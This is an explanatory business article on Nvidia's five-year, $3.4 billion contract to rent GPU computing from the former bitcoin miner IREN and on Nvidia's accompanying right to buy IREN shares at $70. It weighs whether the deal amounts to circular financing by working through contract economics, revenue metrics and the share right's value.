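# Nvidia's $3.4 billion contract to rent GPU computing from IREN, and the dispute over circular financing

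## Nvidia, IREN and the business of renting GPUs

Nvidia is the leading maker of GPUs, the processors on which developers train and run most AI models. IREN is a much smaller, Nasdaq-listed company with Australian roots. It mined bitcoin for most of its history and now rents out computing on Nvidia's GPUs. On 7 May 2026, IREN (2026) announced that Nvidia would pay it about $3.4 billion over five years for computing at its site in Childress, Texas. Nvidia also received a right to buy IREN shares, and the two companies announced a plan to work together on up to 5 gigawatts of data centers. Critics call deals like this circular financing, meaning that a supplier provides money to a customer, who uses it to buy the supplier's products. Judging whether the phrase fits here requires knowing how a company makes money by renting out GPUs and what the figures in its announcements measure.

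### Why AI developers rent

A GPU carries out many simple calculations at once, and training an AI model consists largely of such calculations. One GPU would take too long to train a large model, so developers use a cluster of thousands of GPUs in one place, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on a single job. The cluster IREN is building for Microsoft will have about 76,000 GPUs in four blocks of 19,000, according to a summary of the company's November 2025 call with investors, *IREN Limited Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*.

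A developer that buys a cluster also needs a building, a cooling system, people to keep the machines running, and a grid connection of the size a town might need, which can take years to get. Renting replaces all this with a regular bill, and it is quicker if the provider already has a grid connection. Even companies with many data centers of their own rent. When Microsoft signed with IREN, Sophia (2025) reported for Reuters that demand for AI was exceeding cloud capacity at the big technology companies. Smaller customers may want GPUs only for a while. IREN's update for June 2025, reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, listed contracts ranging from on-demand use to three years.

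### How a neocloud earns its money

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out GPU computing. The name distinguishes it from the hyperscalers, the very large general cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which are sometimes its customers. A neocloud secures land and power, builds or leases a data center, borrows to buy GPUs, and sells the computing under multi-year contracts. IREN advertises that it owns everything from the land and grid connection to the GPUs.

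Its contract with Microsoft, signed on 2 November 2025, is the best documented case. According to IREN's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the American securities regulator, Microsoft will pay about $9.7 billion over an average term of five years, or about $1.94 billion a year, to use Nvidia's GB300 GPUs in four new halls at Childress. With 76,000 GPUs running around the clock, that comes to roughly $2.90 per GPU per hour. Microsoft pays 20 percent of the price of each block before delivery and gets the money back as a credit against its bills from the third year on. This is in effect an interest-free loan to IREN of about $1.9 billion. Microsoft may terminate the contract if IREN misses the agreed delivery dates and does not remedy the failure in time.

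IREN agreed to buy the GPUs, with their servers, network and software, from the computer maker Dell for about $5.8 billion. It estimated that the halls would cost $14 million to $16 million per megawatt of computing equipment, or $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion for the 200 megawatts in the contract. It expected to keep 85 percent of the revenue after paying for power, repairs and other direct costs, but before head office costs and interest. That would be about $8.2 billion over five years, less than the $8.6 billion to $9 billion combined cost of the GPUs and the halls.

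On IREN's own estimates, the contract does not quite cover the spending it requires, even before interest. It may still be worthwhile, because a hall outlasts several generations of GPUs and can take another tenant, and five-year-old GPUs may still earn something. The rate of return therefore depends heavily on how much of the halls' cost is assigned to the first tenant. According to the call summary, IREN expects an annual return of a low double-digit percentage before borrowing, and 25 to 30 percent on its own money after borrowing. Both figures are possible only if later tenants bear part of the halls' cost.

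The gap between those two returns explains why neoclouds borrow so much. If a project earns more than the interest on its loans, the owner keeps the difference, and the less of its own money it has put in, the higher its return on that money. If the project earns less, borrowing reduces the owner's return instead. The lenders take the GPUs and the customer's payments as security. In August 2026 IREN (2026) reported a $3.6 billion loan for the Microsoft GPUs at an average interest rate of 6 percent. Together with the prepayment, the loan covered 96 percent of the GPUs' cost. A $2.4 billion loan for GPUs at Mackenzie, in British Columbia, had a rate of 9 percent. IREN grouped the Mackenzie loan with those for customers without an investment-grade credit rating, whom rating agencies consider more likely to default. The borrower and the kind of equipment were much the same, so the extra three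 percentage points are probably due largely to the customers' weaker credit. A neocloud whose customer has strong credit can borrow at a lower rate than its own finances would allow.

### Megawatts, cooling and service

Neoclouds state their size in megawatts of electric power more often than in GPUs. One reason is that each GPU generation does more work and usually draws more power than the last, so a count of GPUs is not a consistent measure. The other is that power is often the first limit a company reaches. It can order more chips for a data hall, but it can run only as many as the grid connection and cooling can support.

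Data centre capacity can be counted in IT megawatts or gross megawatts. IT megawatts, or "IT load", measure the power that goes to computing equipment. Gross megawatts measure all the power at the site, including cooling, conversion losses and reserve. IREN's slides on the Microsoft contract list the same four halls, Horizon 1 to 4, as 200 megawatts of IT load on one page and 300 megawatts of site power on another. Quartr's *IREN (IREN) Q4 2026 earnings summary* gives the company's 2027 target as 800 megawatts of IT load and 1.2 gigawatts gross. In both cases, the gross figure is 1.5 times the IT load. IREN describes the 5 gigawatts in its plan with Nvidia as secured power, which is a gross figure. At the same ratio, it would support about 3.3 gigawatts of IT load.

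Nearly all the power that enters a GPU leaves it as heat. In an air-cooled hall, fans blow the heat away, which works as long as the machines are not too close together. Liquid cooling pipes a coolant to the chips and removes far more heat from the same space. IREN designed the Horizon halls for racks (cabinets of servers) that draw 130 to 200 kilowatts each, as much as a hundred or more American homes use on average, which is too much for air cooling. Liquid-cooled halls are expensive, and IREN's estimate included an extra $2 million a megawatt, about $400 million in all, to speed up the work so that the four halls would be ready within 2026. Nvidia is renting air-cooled GPUs, which can go into older buildings, including halls that once held mining machines.

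Customers also choose how much of the work to leave to the provider. With bare metal, they rent only the machines and install and run their own software. With a managed service, the provider uses its own software and staff to set up the cluster, divide it among users, monitor it for faults and replace what breaks. Providers earn more per GPU from managed services, but they need skills that bitcoin mining doesn't teach.

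### ARR and backlog

Almost every neocloud announcement includes annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) and backlog, neither of which measures actual revenue. ARR is what a contract or an installed machine would bring in over a full year. IREN calculates it by multiplying the hourly price of a GPU by the 8,760 hours in a year, then adding storage and extras, and warns that the revenue it records may be "materially lower". Backlog is the revenue a company expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned.

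Suppose a neocloud signs a contract on 1 January to rent out 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, every GPU for four years from the day it starts. Half of them start on 1 July. The other half will start the following January. On 31 December the company could truthfully publish any of these figures:

| Measure | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | $70.1 million for the full term, less revenue earned | $65.7 million |
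| ARR under contract | 1,000 GPUs × $2 × 8,760 hours | $17.5 million |
| Operating ARR | 500 GPUs × $2 × 8,760 hours | $8.8 million |
| Revenue earned | 500 GPUs × $2 × 4,416 hours | $4.4 million |

The largest is fifteen times the smallest, though all four describe the same contract on the same day. IREN's own figures vary even more. For the quarter that ended in September 2026, EconoTimes' *IREN Reports $200 Million in AI Cloud Revenue as Mining Income Slips* (2026) gives revenue of $228 million, operating ARR of $1 billion and a backlog of $20.3 billion. Telecompaper's *Iren AI Cloud revenue nearly triples to USD 200 mln* attributes $200 million of the revenue to AI cloud. Four such quarters would total $800 million, which is less than the $1 billion ARR, most likely because ARR counts a full year of income from a GPU that starts work mid-quarter, while that quarter's revenue includes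 only a few weeks.

IREN's figures for contracted ARR also cover different sets of contracts. On the day of the Nvidia deal, IREN put its "ARR under contract" at $3.1 billion, made up of $1.9 billion from Microsoft, $0.7 billion from Nvidia and $0.5 billion from GPUs at Prince George in British Columbia. None of the Microsoft or Nvidia revenue had started. In August the company gave a figure of $4 billion, but only for capacity due in 2026. That excludes Nvidia, whose GPUs IREN expects to start operating from early 2027, so the rise from $3.1 billion to $4 billion understates the growth in contracts with other customers.

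### From bitcoin to GPUs

IREN began in 2018 as an Australian bitcoin miner, Iris Energy, and took its present name in 2024, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI data center firm IREN’s stock soars after it strikes $2.1B deal* (2026). Bitcoin miners compete for newly issued coins by running specialized machines that make enormous numbers of guesses. Electricity is their main running cost, so a miner's chief skill is finding cheap power in bulk and building simple halls next to it. The mining machines are useless for AI, but AI data centers can use the same power supply. The Energy Mag, a trade publication, describes an industry-wide move toward AI contracts, as miners with large power supplies try to escape swings in the bitcoin price.

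IREN built its GPU business slowly at first. It had about 1,900 Nvidia GPUs in June 2025, up 132 percent in a year by its own report, so it must have had around 800 in mid-2024. In June 2025 it was running 810 megawatts of data centers, nearly all for mining, including 750 megawatts at its largest site, Childress. AI cloud brought in $16.4 million in the year to that June, against $484.6 million from mining. IREN stopped expanding its mining the same June to concentrate on AI. The Microsoft contract followed in November. It covered about forty times as many GPUs as IREN had owned in June and was worth more each year than the company had ever taken in.

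IREN still lacked software. In the first week of May 2026, three days before the Nvidia announcement, it agreed to buy Mirantis, which makes software for running data centers, for $625 million. Mirantis had 650 employees. MarketBeat (2026) lists its k0rdent AI, a product for setting up and monitoring GPU clusters, among the reasons for the purchase. IREN said Mirantis would support the Nvidia contract, which makes sense because Nvidia was buying a managed service rather than bare metal. IREN completed the purchase by the end of August.

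IREN was still early in this change when it signed, according to the accounts it published with the Nvidia news (IREN, 2026). In the three months to March 2026 it took in $111.2 million from mining and $33.6 million from AI cloud. Mining revenue was down by a third from the quarter before, partly because bitcoin had fallen and partly because IREN was removing mining machines to make room for GPUs. AI cloud revenue had nearly doubled, but four quarters at that level would bring in about $134 million, less than a twentieth of the $3.1 billion "under contract".

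IREN's net loss was $247.8 million. More than half of that, $140.4 million, was impairment, mostly on retired mining machines. Impairment is a write-down of assets that uses no cash at the time. Without it, IREN would still have made an operating loss of about $93 million. The company spent almost $1.4 billion on buildings and hardware in the quarter, more than nine times its revenue, and its cash fell from $3.3 billion to $2.2 billion. It owed $3.7 billion on convertible notes, which is debt that lenders can exchange for shares. IREN needed to sign customers that lenders would trust, and to do so before most of its data halls were ready.

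IREN's 1,900 GPUs in June 2025 were Nvidia chips, as are the 76,000 for Microsoft, which IREN buys through Dell. IREN is one of many companies that borrow money to buy Nvidia's chips and rent them to others. Under the cloud contract, Nvidia itself will rent its chips from IREN, a former bitcoin miner, at data centers in Texas, though it designs them and could presumably keep as many as it wanted for much less than a customer pays.

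## What the contract commits each company to

Under the cloud contract, Nvidia will pay IREN about $3.4 billion over five years to run a cluster of Nvidia GPUs, which Nvidia will use for its internal AI and research work. IREN (2026) gave the main terms on 7 May, in its results for the quarter to March. The GPUs are air-cooled Blackwell models, from the same generation as Microsoft's GB300s. IREN will install them in 60 megawatts of existing data center capacity at Childress and aims to start bringing them into service in early 2027. Some early news reports misstated the contract's value as £3.4 billion or $3.54 billion.

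The cloud contract is the only part of the May announcement that obliges Nvidia to pay IREN anything. Nvidia may let its right to buy IREN shares lapse, and the 5-gigawatt plan is a collaboration on how IREN equips its sites that includes no order. IREN listed the share right under that plan, not under the cloud contract. The contract covers 60 megawatts, or 1.2 percent of the plan's 5 gigawatts.

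IREN has to supply the building, power, GPUs and staff. Because this is a managed service, IREN must also keep the cluster working, partly with software from Mirantis.

### What a year of service is worth

The contract averages $680 million a year over five years, which IREN rounds to $0.7 billion. IREN's AI cloud revenue was $200 million in the quarter to September 2026. At that rate, the contract would add about 85 percent to its annual AI cloud revenue. The first year will probably bring in less than $680 million, because the GPUs will start in stages. If they started at an even rate from January to June 2027, and Nvidia paid for each one from its first day, IREN would earn about $510 million from the contract in 2027.

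The price per megawatt is harder to work out because IREN did not specify whether the 60 megawatts are IT load or gross power. They are probably gross, since the same release gives the company's 2027 target as 1,210 megawatts, which is gross. At the Horizon halls' ratio of 1.5 gross megawatts per IT megawatt, the buildings would support 40 megawatts of IT load, and Nvidia would pay $17 million a year for each IT megawatt. Former mining halls may use less of their power for cooling, which would raise the IT load and lower the price per megawatt. If all 60 megawatts reached the computers, the price would be $11.3 million, the lowest possible figure.

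Microsoft's contract of November 2025 works out at $9.7 million a year per IT megawatt. Prices then rose. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's call with analysts on 5 November, gives about $17 million for five-year contracts that IREN signed between July and September, and $22 million for one it signed after that. Nvidia agreed to pay more than Microsoft had six months earlier, and probably no more than other customers agreed to pay later in the year. This suggests that Nvidia paid roughly the market price rather than overpaying to help IREN, but the evidence is weak because the contracts cover different GPUs and different amounts of service, and none of the other prices dates from May, when Nvidia signed.

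The contract looks better for IREN than Microsoft's because IREN should recover the cost of the equipment, about $1.6 billion, sooner. IREN measures payback by dividing the cost of the GPUs and related equipment by a year's revenue after direct costs. If it keeps 85 percent of revenue after direct costs, as it expected to with Microsoft, payback takes about 2.8 years on Nvidia's contract and 3.5 years on Microsoft's. In August, IREN put the payback on its recent three-year contracts at about two years.

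The contracts differ more in the cost of buildings. On the same assumption, Nvidia's payments would leave IREN about $1.3 billion over five years after direct costs and equipment, and IREN already owns the halls. Microsoft's payments would leave about $2.4 billion, which is less than the new halls for that contract will cost. IREN must still pay for the refit, interest and head office out of the $1.3 billion. A managed service also needs more engineers, so the assumed 85 percent margin may be too high. At 75 percent, about $950 million would be left.

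### From mining hall to working cluster

Before Nvidia can use the cluster, IREN has to clear and refit the halls, buy the GPUs, install and test them, and get Nvidia to accept the result.

The halls were built for bitcoin mining, which needs little more than power and airflow. If the power fails for ten minutes, a miner loses ten minutes' income. But a training job running on thousands of GPUs can stop when a single network link fails, so the refitted halls need a fast network and steadier power and cooling. On its May results call, IREN described the cost of the refit as modest, which is plausible because the buildings and the grid connection are already there.

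IREN also recorded $638.8 million in impairment charges in the year to June 2026, mainly on mining hardware that it retired as it converted its sites to AI. The figure covers all its sites. By November, mining revenue had fallen to $28 million a quarter, and chief financial officer Anthony Lewis aimed to finish most of the move out of mining by the end of December, 金融界 reported.

On 19 May, twelve days after IREN announced the cloud contract, one of its subsidiaries agreed to buy air-cooled Blackwell systems from Dell for $1.6 billion. The price covers GPUs, servers, storage, networking, integration and warranties, according to IREN's notice to the US securities regulator. In the notice, IREN assigns the equipment to a "previously announced $3.4 billion managed services AI cloud contract" at Childress. This must be the Nvidia contract, although the notice does not name Nvidia.

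The payment terms put the early risk on IREN. Dell will ship the equipment in batches, and IREN must pay for each batch within 30 days of shipping, even if a hall is late or Nvidia finds a fault and refuses to accept the cluster. The parent company unconditionally guarantees its subsidiary's obligations. Ordering early should give IREN some protection from rising hardware prices, but IREN warned in its August results that suppliers may raise prices on orders it has already placed, and that it may be unable to pass the increase on to customers.

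IREN plans to borrow for the purchase. In May it was "advancing GPU financing" for the order, but in November it still did not have the loan. 金融界 lists financing for the air-cooled GPUs at Childress among the company's near-term priorities, supported by the contracts with Nvidia and an unnamed AI lab. Nvidia's credit should help, since Lewis counted Nvidia, like Microsoft, as an investment-grade customer. At the 6 and 9 percent that IREN pays on its Microsoft and Mackenzie loans, interest on $1.6 billion would be $96 million to $144 million in the first year. IREN can pay Dell before the loan arrives, since it had about $3.5 billion of unrestricted cash at the end of September, but it needs the same cash for its other building projects.

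Installation means putting the servers in racks and connecting them to power, cooling and the network. Commissioning is the testing that follows, first of single machines and then of the whole cluster under load. IREN took about 14 months to get from groundworks to a working cluster in the first Horizon hall. It compares this with the property firm JLL's industry average of 18 months for a 50-megawatt data center without GPUs. For Nvidia, IREN has allowed eight to ten months from the announcement, which is realistic only because the halls already exist.

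The last step is acceptance, when the customer agrees that the cluster works as promised. IREN's notes on ARR make revenue subject to "commissioning, testing and customer acceptance" in the months after it delivers a data center. IREN can therefore have GPUs running but earn nothing from them until the customer accepts the cluster. Each month of delay on Nvidia's cluster would hold back about $57 million of revenue at the full rate, while interest on the equipment would cost IREN $8 million to $12 million.

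### Terms missing from the announcements

If the five years begin when Nvidia accepts each batch of GPUs, a delay would only postpone that revenue, but if the contract has a fixed end date, IREN would lose it. IREN did not specify which applies in its announcements of 7 and 26 May, and it omitted several other terms that would show how the two companies divide the risk.

It is unclear how much Nvidia is paying in advance, if anything. Microsoft's contract sets prepayment at 20 percent of the price. In August IREN reported that recent customers were prepaying 45 to 55 percent of the cost of their GPUs, and by November a new five-year customer had agreed to about 90 percent. A 50 percent prepayment on a $1.6 billion order would give IREN $800 million that it did not have to borrow. Nvidia may well be prepaying less than that, or nothing, because its credit is strong and Daniel Roberts, IREN's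 co-chief executive, told analysts in November that customers with weaker credit usually prepay more. IREN plans to borrow for the GPUs, but Nvidia could still be prepaying part of the cost, since IREN used both a loan and a prepayment to buy Microsoft's GPUs.

The May announcements also do not state a minimum payment. Many large computing contracts require the customer to pay for capacity whether or not it uses it. IREN includes the full $3.4 billion in its backlog, which suggests that Nvidia has made such a commitment but does not prove it. IREN did not say whether Nvidia may let other companies use the cluster.

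Termination rights matter most before service starts, when IREN may already have paid for the GPUs. Nvidia may have a right like Microsoft's to leave if IREN delivers late. In the market of late 2026, IREN could probably have found another customer at a higher price, so losing Nvidia would have hurt it less than the size of the contract suggests. The loss would be much more serious if rental prices had fallen, and a customer would also be more likely to leave then because it could rent the same computing for less elsewhere.

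Once the cluster is running, the main question is what IREN owes Nvidia for poor service. Cloud contracts usually set a service level, such as the share of time the machines must be available, and give the customer credits against later bills if the provider falls short. If Nvidia's credits were proportional to the shortfall, each percentage point of missed availability would cost IREN $6.8 million a year. Some contracts also let the customer claim damages or end the contract after repeated failures. IREN warns investors of all these possibilities, but in general terms that cover every customer.

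Renewal could be worth a lot to either side. The GPUs Nvidia is renting will no longer be the newest generation when service starts, as IREN expected the first chips of the next generation, Vera Rubin, at the end of 2026. But old GPUs do not always lose their value. In the autumn of 2026, IREN re-let some H100s, an older Nvidia model, on multi-year contracts at twice their original price. If GPUs are scarce again in 2032, Nvidia would benefit if it can extend its contract at the old price; otherwise IREN would. If they are plentiful, IREN would have to find a use for five-year-old machines.

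IREN did not give the number of GPUs on the May call, and the 60 megawatts are only a rough guide to it. According to Lewis, IREN uses Nvidia software that lets it install more GPUs than its power supply could run at full load. The software slows the GPUs down in the rare cases when they would otherwise draw too much power.

### Why the ARR under contract included 2027 revenue

IREN's May results list two ARR figures under the heading of the 2026 expansion, $3.1 billion "under contract" and a target of $3.7 billion by the end of the year. According to the notes at the end of the release, the two figures cover different GPUs, so the $0.6 billion difference is not the amount of new contracts IREN needed to reach its target.

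The $3.1 billion under contract includes $0.7 billion from Nvidia, but the $3.7 billion target for 2026 does not, because the GPUs for Nvidia's contract are part of the 2027 expansion. The target consists of $1.9 billion from Microsoft and $1.8 billion from about 74,000 other GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress. Of that $1.8 billion, IREN had contracts for only the $0.5 billion at Prince George. It had therefore sold $2.4 billion of its 2026 target and had $1.3 billion still to sell, more than twice the apparent gap of $0.6 billion. IREN did publish the components, but pairing the two totals in the headline was misleading.

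When IREN announced the Dell order on 26 May, it added Nvidia's $0.7 billion to the target, raising it to $4.4 billion. It tied the higher target to the start of service to Nvidia in early 2027, which removed the mismatch.

| Date in 2026 | ARR figure | What it covers | Nvidia included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $3.1 billion under contract | Microsoft, Nvidia and Prince George | Yes |
| 7 May | $3.7 billion by the end of 2026 | Microsoft and other GPUs, partly unsold | No |
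| 26 May | $4.4 billion once Nvidia's GPUs start | The $3.7 billion plus Nvidia | Yes |
| 27 August | $4 billion by 31 December | Contracts for 2026 capacity | No |
| 5 November | More than $4 billion by 31 January 2027 | The August target, postponed | No |

On a like-for-like basis, IREN's contracts for 2026 capacity grew from $2.4 billion in May to $4 billion in August, and none of the increase came from Nvidia.

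### Delivery up to December 2026

IREN postponed the $4 billion target on 5 November. In a filing that day, cited in EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026), IREN warned that a design change requested by a customer and suppliers' timing could delay the target further, to the end of February. Roberts told analysts on the call that the customer was Microsoft.

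Roberts said IREN handed over the first Horizon hall in August, and Microsoft then asked it to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that all 200 megawatts could serve the newest AI models. The second hall was built, and Dell was testing the GPUs in it. The third had all its GPUs on site, and the fourth was due to receive them within weeks. Roberts said the extra cost came from new cables and labor, called it immaterial, and said the change would not lead to penalties.

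Investors had reason to question this explanation. Reuters had reported the same day that Microsoft was examining its projects with IREN and other neoclouds more strictly, and IREN's shares fell about 17 percent before the results came out. Roberts also has an obvious interest in presenting the delay as a customer's upgrade. Still, $9.6 billion of Microsoft's $9.7 billion contract remained in IREN's backlog, so Microsoft had not reduced the contract, and the state of the other halls fits a postponement better than a cancellation.

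The network change shows how a customer's request can delay revenue after IREN considers a hall delivered. It does not directly affect Nvidia's cluster, which will occupy different halls with a different cooling system. But the two projects share a site and a supplier, and if the Microsoft work runs to the end of February, it will overlap with the planned start for Nvidia.

At the end of September, Nvidia still accounted for $3.4 billion of the backlog, or 17 percent, as expected for a service that had not begun. In November, an analyst asked how much of the 500 megawatts of IT load planned for 2027 IREN had already sold. Roberts gave no figure but confirmed that the 500 megawatts included Nvidia's cluster. According to 金融界, he scheduled the air-cooled halls at Childress for 2027 without naming a month, which is consistent with the "early 2027" given in May but does not confirm it. On 4 December,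 EconoTimes repeated the January target and the possible extension to the end of February, and reported no further change. If Nvidia's first GPUs start in those weeks, they could help IREN's ARR pass $4 billion before all the capacity it promised for 2026 is running.

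## Nvidia's right to buy IREN shares at $70

The GPUs that IREN installs for the cloud contract will probably also bring Nvidia closer to owning part of IREN. On the day the companies announced the contract, IREN gave Nvidia a right to buy up to 30 million of its shares at $70 each. Buying all of them would cost $2.1 billion. Nvidia did not commit to buying any, but the figure was soon described as an investment. Reuters' *Nvidia to invest up to $2.1 billion in IREN* (2026) is typical. Its first sentence describes Nvidia as investing the money, and it mentions the right to buy only in a later bullet point. IREN's Daniel Roberts also spoke of Nvidia's $2.1 billion investment on the results call that day before he explained the conditions.

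### Terms of the share right

Nvidia's right to buy the shares lasts five years. NVIDIA (2026) said in a joint release with IREN that the right is "subject to certain conditions including regulatory" but did not name the regulators. Competition or foreign investment authorities in Australia or the United States might have to approve a purchase.

In its results release, IREN added that the sale would be a private placement, meaning it would issue new shares directly to Nvidia rather than offer them to the public. The number of shares is subject to "certain adjustments", which IREN did not list. Such rights usually adjust for share splits. If IREN split each share in two, Nvidia could buy 60 million shares at $35 each, for the same total.

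IREN said it had agreed to "sell" the right, but neither company gave a price for it in the May releases. Nvidia would pay the $2.1 billion for the shares themselves. If Nvidia paid nothing for the right, IREN gave up something of value in return for the rest of the partnership.

### What the right is worth

If IREN's share price is above $70, Nvidia can use the right to gain the difference between that price and $70 on each share it may buy at that point. Below $70, Nvidia has no reason to use the right, because it could buy shares for less on the stock market. The table shows the gain if all the shares have vested, and if only a quarter of them (7.5 million) have.

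| IREN share price | Gain per share | Gain on 30 million shares | Gain on 7.5 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $70 or less | None | None | None |
| $85 | $15 | $450 million | $112.5 million |
| $100 | $30 | $900 million | $225 million |
| $140 | $70 | $2.1 billion | $525 million |

Any gain for Nvidia comes at the expense of IREN's other shareholders. If IREN's shares traded at $100, the company would receive $2.1 billion for shares it could otherwise have sold for about $3 billion. IREN's market value in November implies about 394 million existing shares, so Nvidia would own roughly 7 percent of the company after buying all 30 million.

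Until it expires, the right is worth more than the table shows, because the share price may still rise and Nvidia need not buy if it falls. Traders often account for this with the Black–Scholes formula, which uses the share price, the purchase price, the time left, the interest rate and the volatility of the shares. Assuming 4 percent interest and annual volatility of 60 to 80 percent, the full right would have been worth about $850 million to $1.1 billion on 7 May. By 6 November, after a steep fall in the share price, it would have been worth $150 million to $260 million. These estimates are too high because they treat the 30 million shares as already vested, but they show that the right had considerable value in May even though the share price was below $70.

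Nvidia also has a financial reason to wait. IREN pays no dividend, so Nvidia would earn no income by owning the shares early, and it would bear the loss if they later fell below $70. Unless it wanted voting rights or wanted to help IREN with cash, it would do best to keep the right until shortly before it expires, presumably in May 2031. IREN's shares could therefore trade above $70 for years without IREN receiving any of the $2.1 billion.

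### Vesting at up to 600,000 GPUs

The right vests only as IREN deploys Nvidia GPUs at its sites, and Nvidia can use only the part that has vested. According to IREN's transcript of the May call, Roberts told analysts that the right would vest in full at 600,000 GPUs. He did not say how much would vest at lower numbers.

Assuming vesting is spread evenly, each GPU gives Nvidia the right to buy 50 shares for $3,500. The shares may well vest in larger steps. With blocks of 100,000 GPUs, for example, Nvidia would gain the right to buy 5 million shares only after each full block. It is also unclear whether GPUs that IREN was already running in May count toward vesting.

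In May, IREN's target was 150,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, a quarter of the 600,000 needed for full vesting. Those 150,000 would use 480 megawatts of gross capacity, or 3.2 kilowatts each. At that rate, 600,000 GPUs would need about 1.9 gigawatts, and more if newer models draw more power. IREN's target for 2027 is only 1.21 gigawatts, so full vesting before 2028 looks unlikely even if everything goes to plan. Full vesting would not require all of the 5 gigawatts that the companies plan to build at IREN's sites using Nvidia's data center designs.

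The larger obstacle is the cost of the GPUs. IREN is paying Dell about $76,000 per GPU for Microsoft's cluster, including servers, network and software. At that price, 600,000 GPUs would cost about $46 billion, more than five times IREN's market value in early November. Nvidia's $2.1 billion would cover less than 5 percent of that cost.

IREN has to buy and install GPUs before the matching part of the right vests, so Nvidia's payment for the shares would also come too late to fund those GPUs. At best it could help pay for the next ones. Roberts presented this as a strength, telling analysts that Nvidia's capital was "directly tied to execution", but it is also a drawback for a company that has to pay its supplier within 30 days of shipping.

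### IREN's share price since May

IREN's shares closed at $56.85 on 7 May, so they had to rise 23 percent to reach $70. They gained about 9 percent in late trading after the announcement, to roughly $62. But on 20 May they closed at $52.71, even after rising 10 percent that day, according to MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026).

By November the shares had lost about two-thirds of their May value. They closed at $18.03 on 5 November, the day IREN postponed its revenue target. The next day they rose 20 percent to $21.64, according to Jones (2026), in *IREN (NASDAQ:IREN) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $0.06 EPS*. The price would have to more than triple from there before the right was worth using. The highest price in the 52 weeks to 6 November was $70.71, at which Nvidia would have gained 71 cents a share on any shares that had vested.

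There is no sign that the fall in IREN's share price came from a share split, which lowers the price of each share without reducing the value of the owners' holdings. Data providers normally restate past prices after a split, so a three-for-one split would have reduced the prices that news outlets published in May to less than $20 in the restated record. In November the average price over the previous 200 trading days was still $43.77, which fits the May prices as published. The fall was also recent, as the 50-day average was $36.25, twice the close on 5 November.

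Some analysts still expected a recovery. Jones lists price targets of $100 from Bernstein and $85 from Compass Point, and the right would be profitable at either price. Both targets date from August, however, before most of the fall in the share price. B. Riley cut its target from $91 to $64 at the end of October, and Cantor Fitzgerald cut its own from $99 to $47 on 6 November. Both firms remained positive about the shares, but Nvidia would gain nothing by exercising the right at either of their new targets.

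IREN can't count on receiving the $2.1 billion at these share prices. If Nvidia used the whole right with the shares at $21.64, it would pay $2.1 billion for stock worth about $650 million on the market. Nvidia's shareholders would be unlikely to welcome giving IREN the extra $1.45 billion or so.

IREN has had to raise money in other ways. On 14 May, a week after the Nvidia announcement, it issued convertible notes and received about $2.96 billion after fees, according to a company notice reproduced by FinancialReports. This was more than the $2.1 billion the share right could bring in, and it did not depend on installing GPUs. In November IREN planned to spend about $15 billion more by the end of June 2027, and it had cash and committed funding for about $9 billion of that. To raise $2.1 billion by selling new shares at $21.64, IREN would have to issue 97 million, about a quarter of the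 number that already exist, compared with 30 million at Nvidia's price of $70.

Nvidia could still help in other ways. On the May call, Roberts told analysts that the companies were discussing "other support mechanisms" in case IREN needed them, but he gave no details. Nvidia might, for instance, buy shares near the market price or agree to a price below $70, but either would require a new agreement.

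### The opposite of AMD's deal with OpenAI

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, also made a deal in October 2025 that combined chips with a right to buy shares. The deal gave OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. That right vests as OpenAI deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets, up to $600.

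AMD gives shares to OpenAI, its customer, which works like a discount on the chips. OpenAI pays almost nothing for the shares, so it keeps nearly the full value of each one that vests. In IREN's deal, the customer gives the supplier a right to buy shares, and the number of shares grows as IREN installs more of Nvidia's chips. This works more like a surcharge that applies only if IREN's shares trade above $70. If the right vested evenly and the shares traded at $100, the surcharge would be $1,500 per GPU, or about 2 percent of what IREN pays Dell for each GPU it installs for Microsoft.

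The cash would also move in a different direction. OpenAI would pay AMD, its chip supplier, only $1.6 million for all 160 million shares, too little to be a useful source of funds for AMD. Nvidia could pay IREN a substantial sum, which IREN could spend on more Nvidia chips. The share right is therefore relevant to the dispute over circular financing, even though no money moved when IREN issued it.

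IREN probably granted Nvidia the share right in the hope of getting help that it could not easily buy. Roberts told analysts that Nvidia's introductions and referrals were bringing in customers so readily that "you don't need a sales team in this market". His team had spent much of the previous two weeks at Nvidia's offices, working out how to serve different kinds of customers. An association with Nvidia could also reassure lenders, although the share right does not oblige Nvidia to repay any of IREN's debts.

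A 2 percent bonus is small next to what Nvidia earns from selling the chips, so it gives Nvidia little added reason to make a sale. It could matter more when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can then sell everything it makes and a small bonus might decide which of two similar customers gets a delivery first. IREN's advantage shrinks if the other customer has given Nvidia a similar right. Quartz (2026) describes a pattern of such arrangements across Nvidia's suppliers and customers, including positions or options in Corning and Marvell Technology. The bonus is also a weaker incentive with IREN's shares at about $20, since each additional GPU then adds only a right to buy shares that may never be worth using.

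### The link to the cloud contract

None of the companies' main announcements from May makes the cloud contract and the share right conditional on each other. The joint release covers the share right without mentioning the cloud contract, and IREN's results release lists the two separately. IREN's notice about the Dell order connects the GPUs to the $3.4 billion contract, not to any share purchase by Nvidia.

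These are summaries, and the full agreements could contain a clause linking the share right to the cloud contract. For example, the securities purchase agreement might cancel the unvested part of the right if Nvidia broke the cloud contract. But under the published terms, Nvidia could let the share right lapse and still owe IREN for the computing.

The companies clearly regard the cloud contract and the share right as related. Roberts called the contract "the first step" in the partnership, and IREN announced both on the same day. The companies may also have negotiated them together, in which case IREN might have granted the share right partly to win the contract. Nvidia would then effectively be paying somewhat less than $3.4 billion for its computing.

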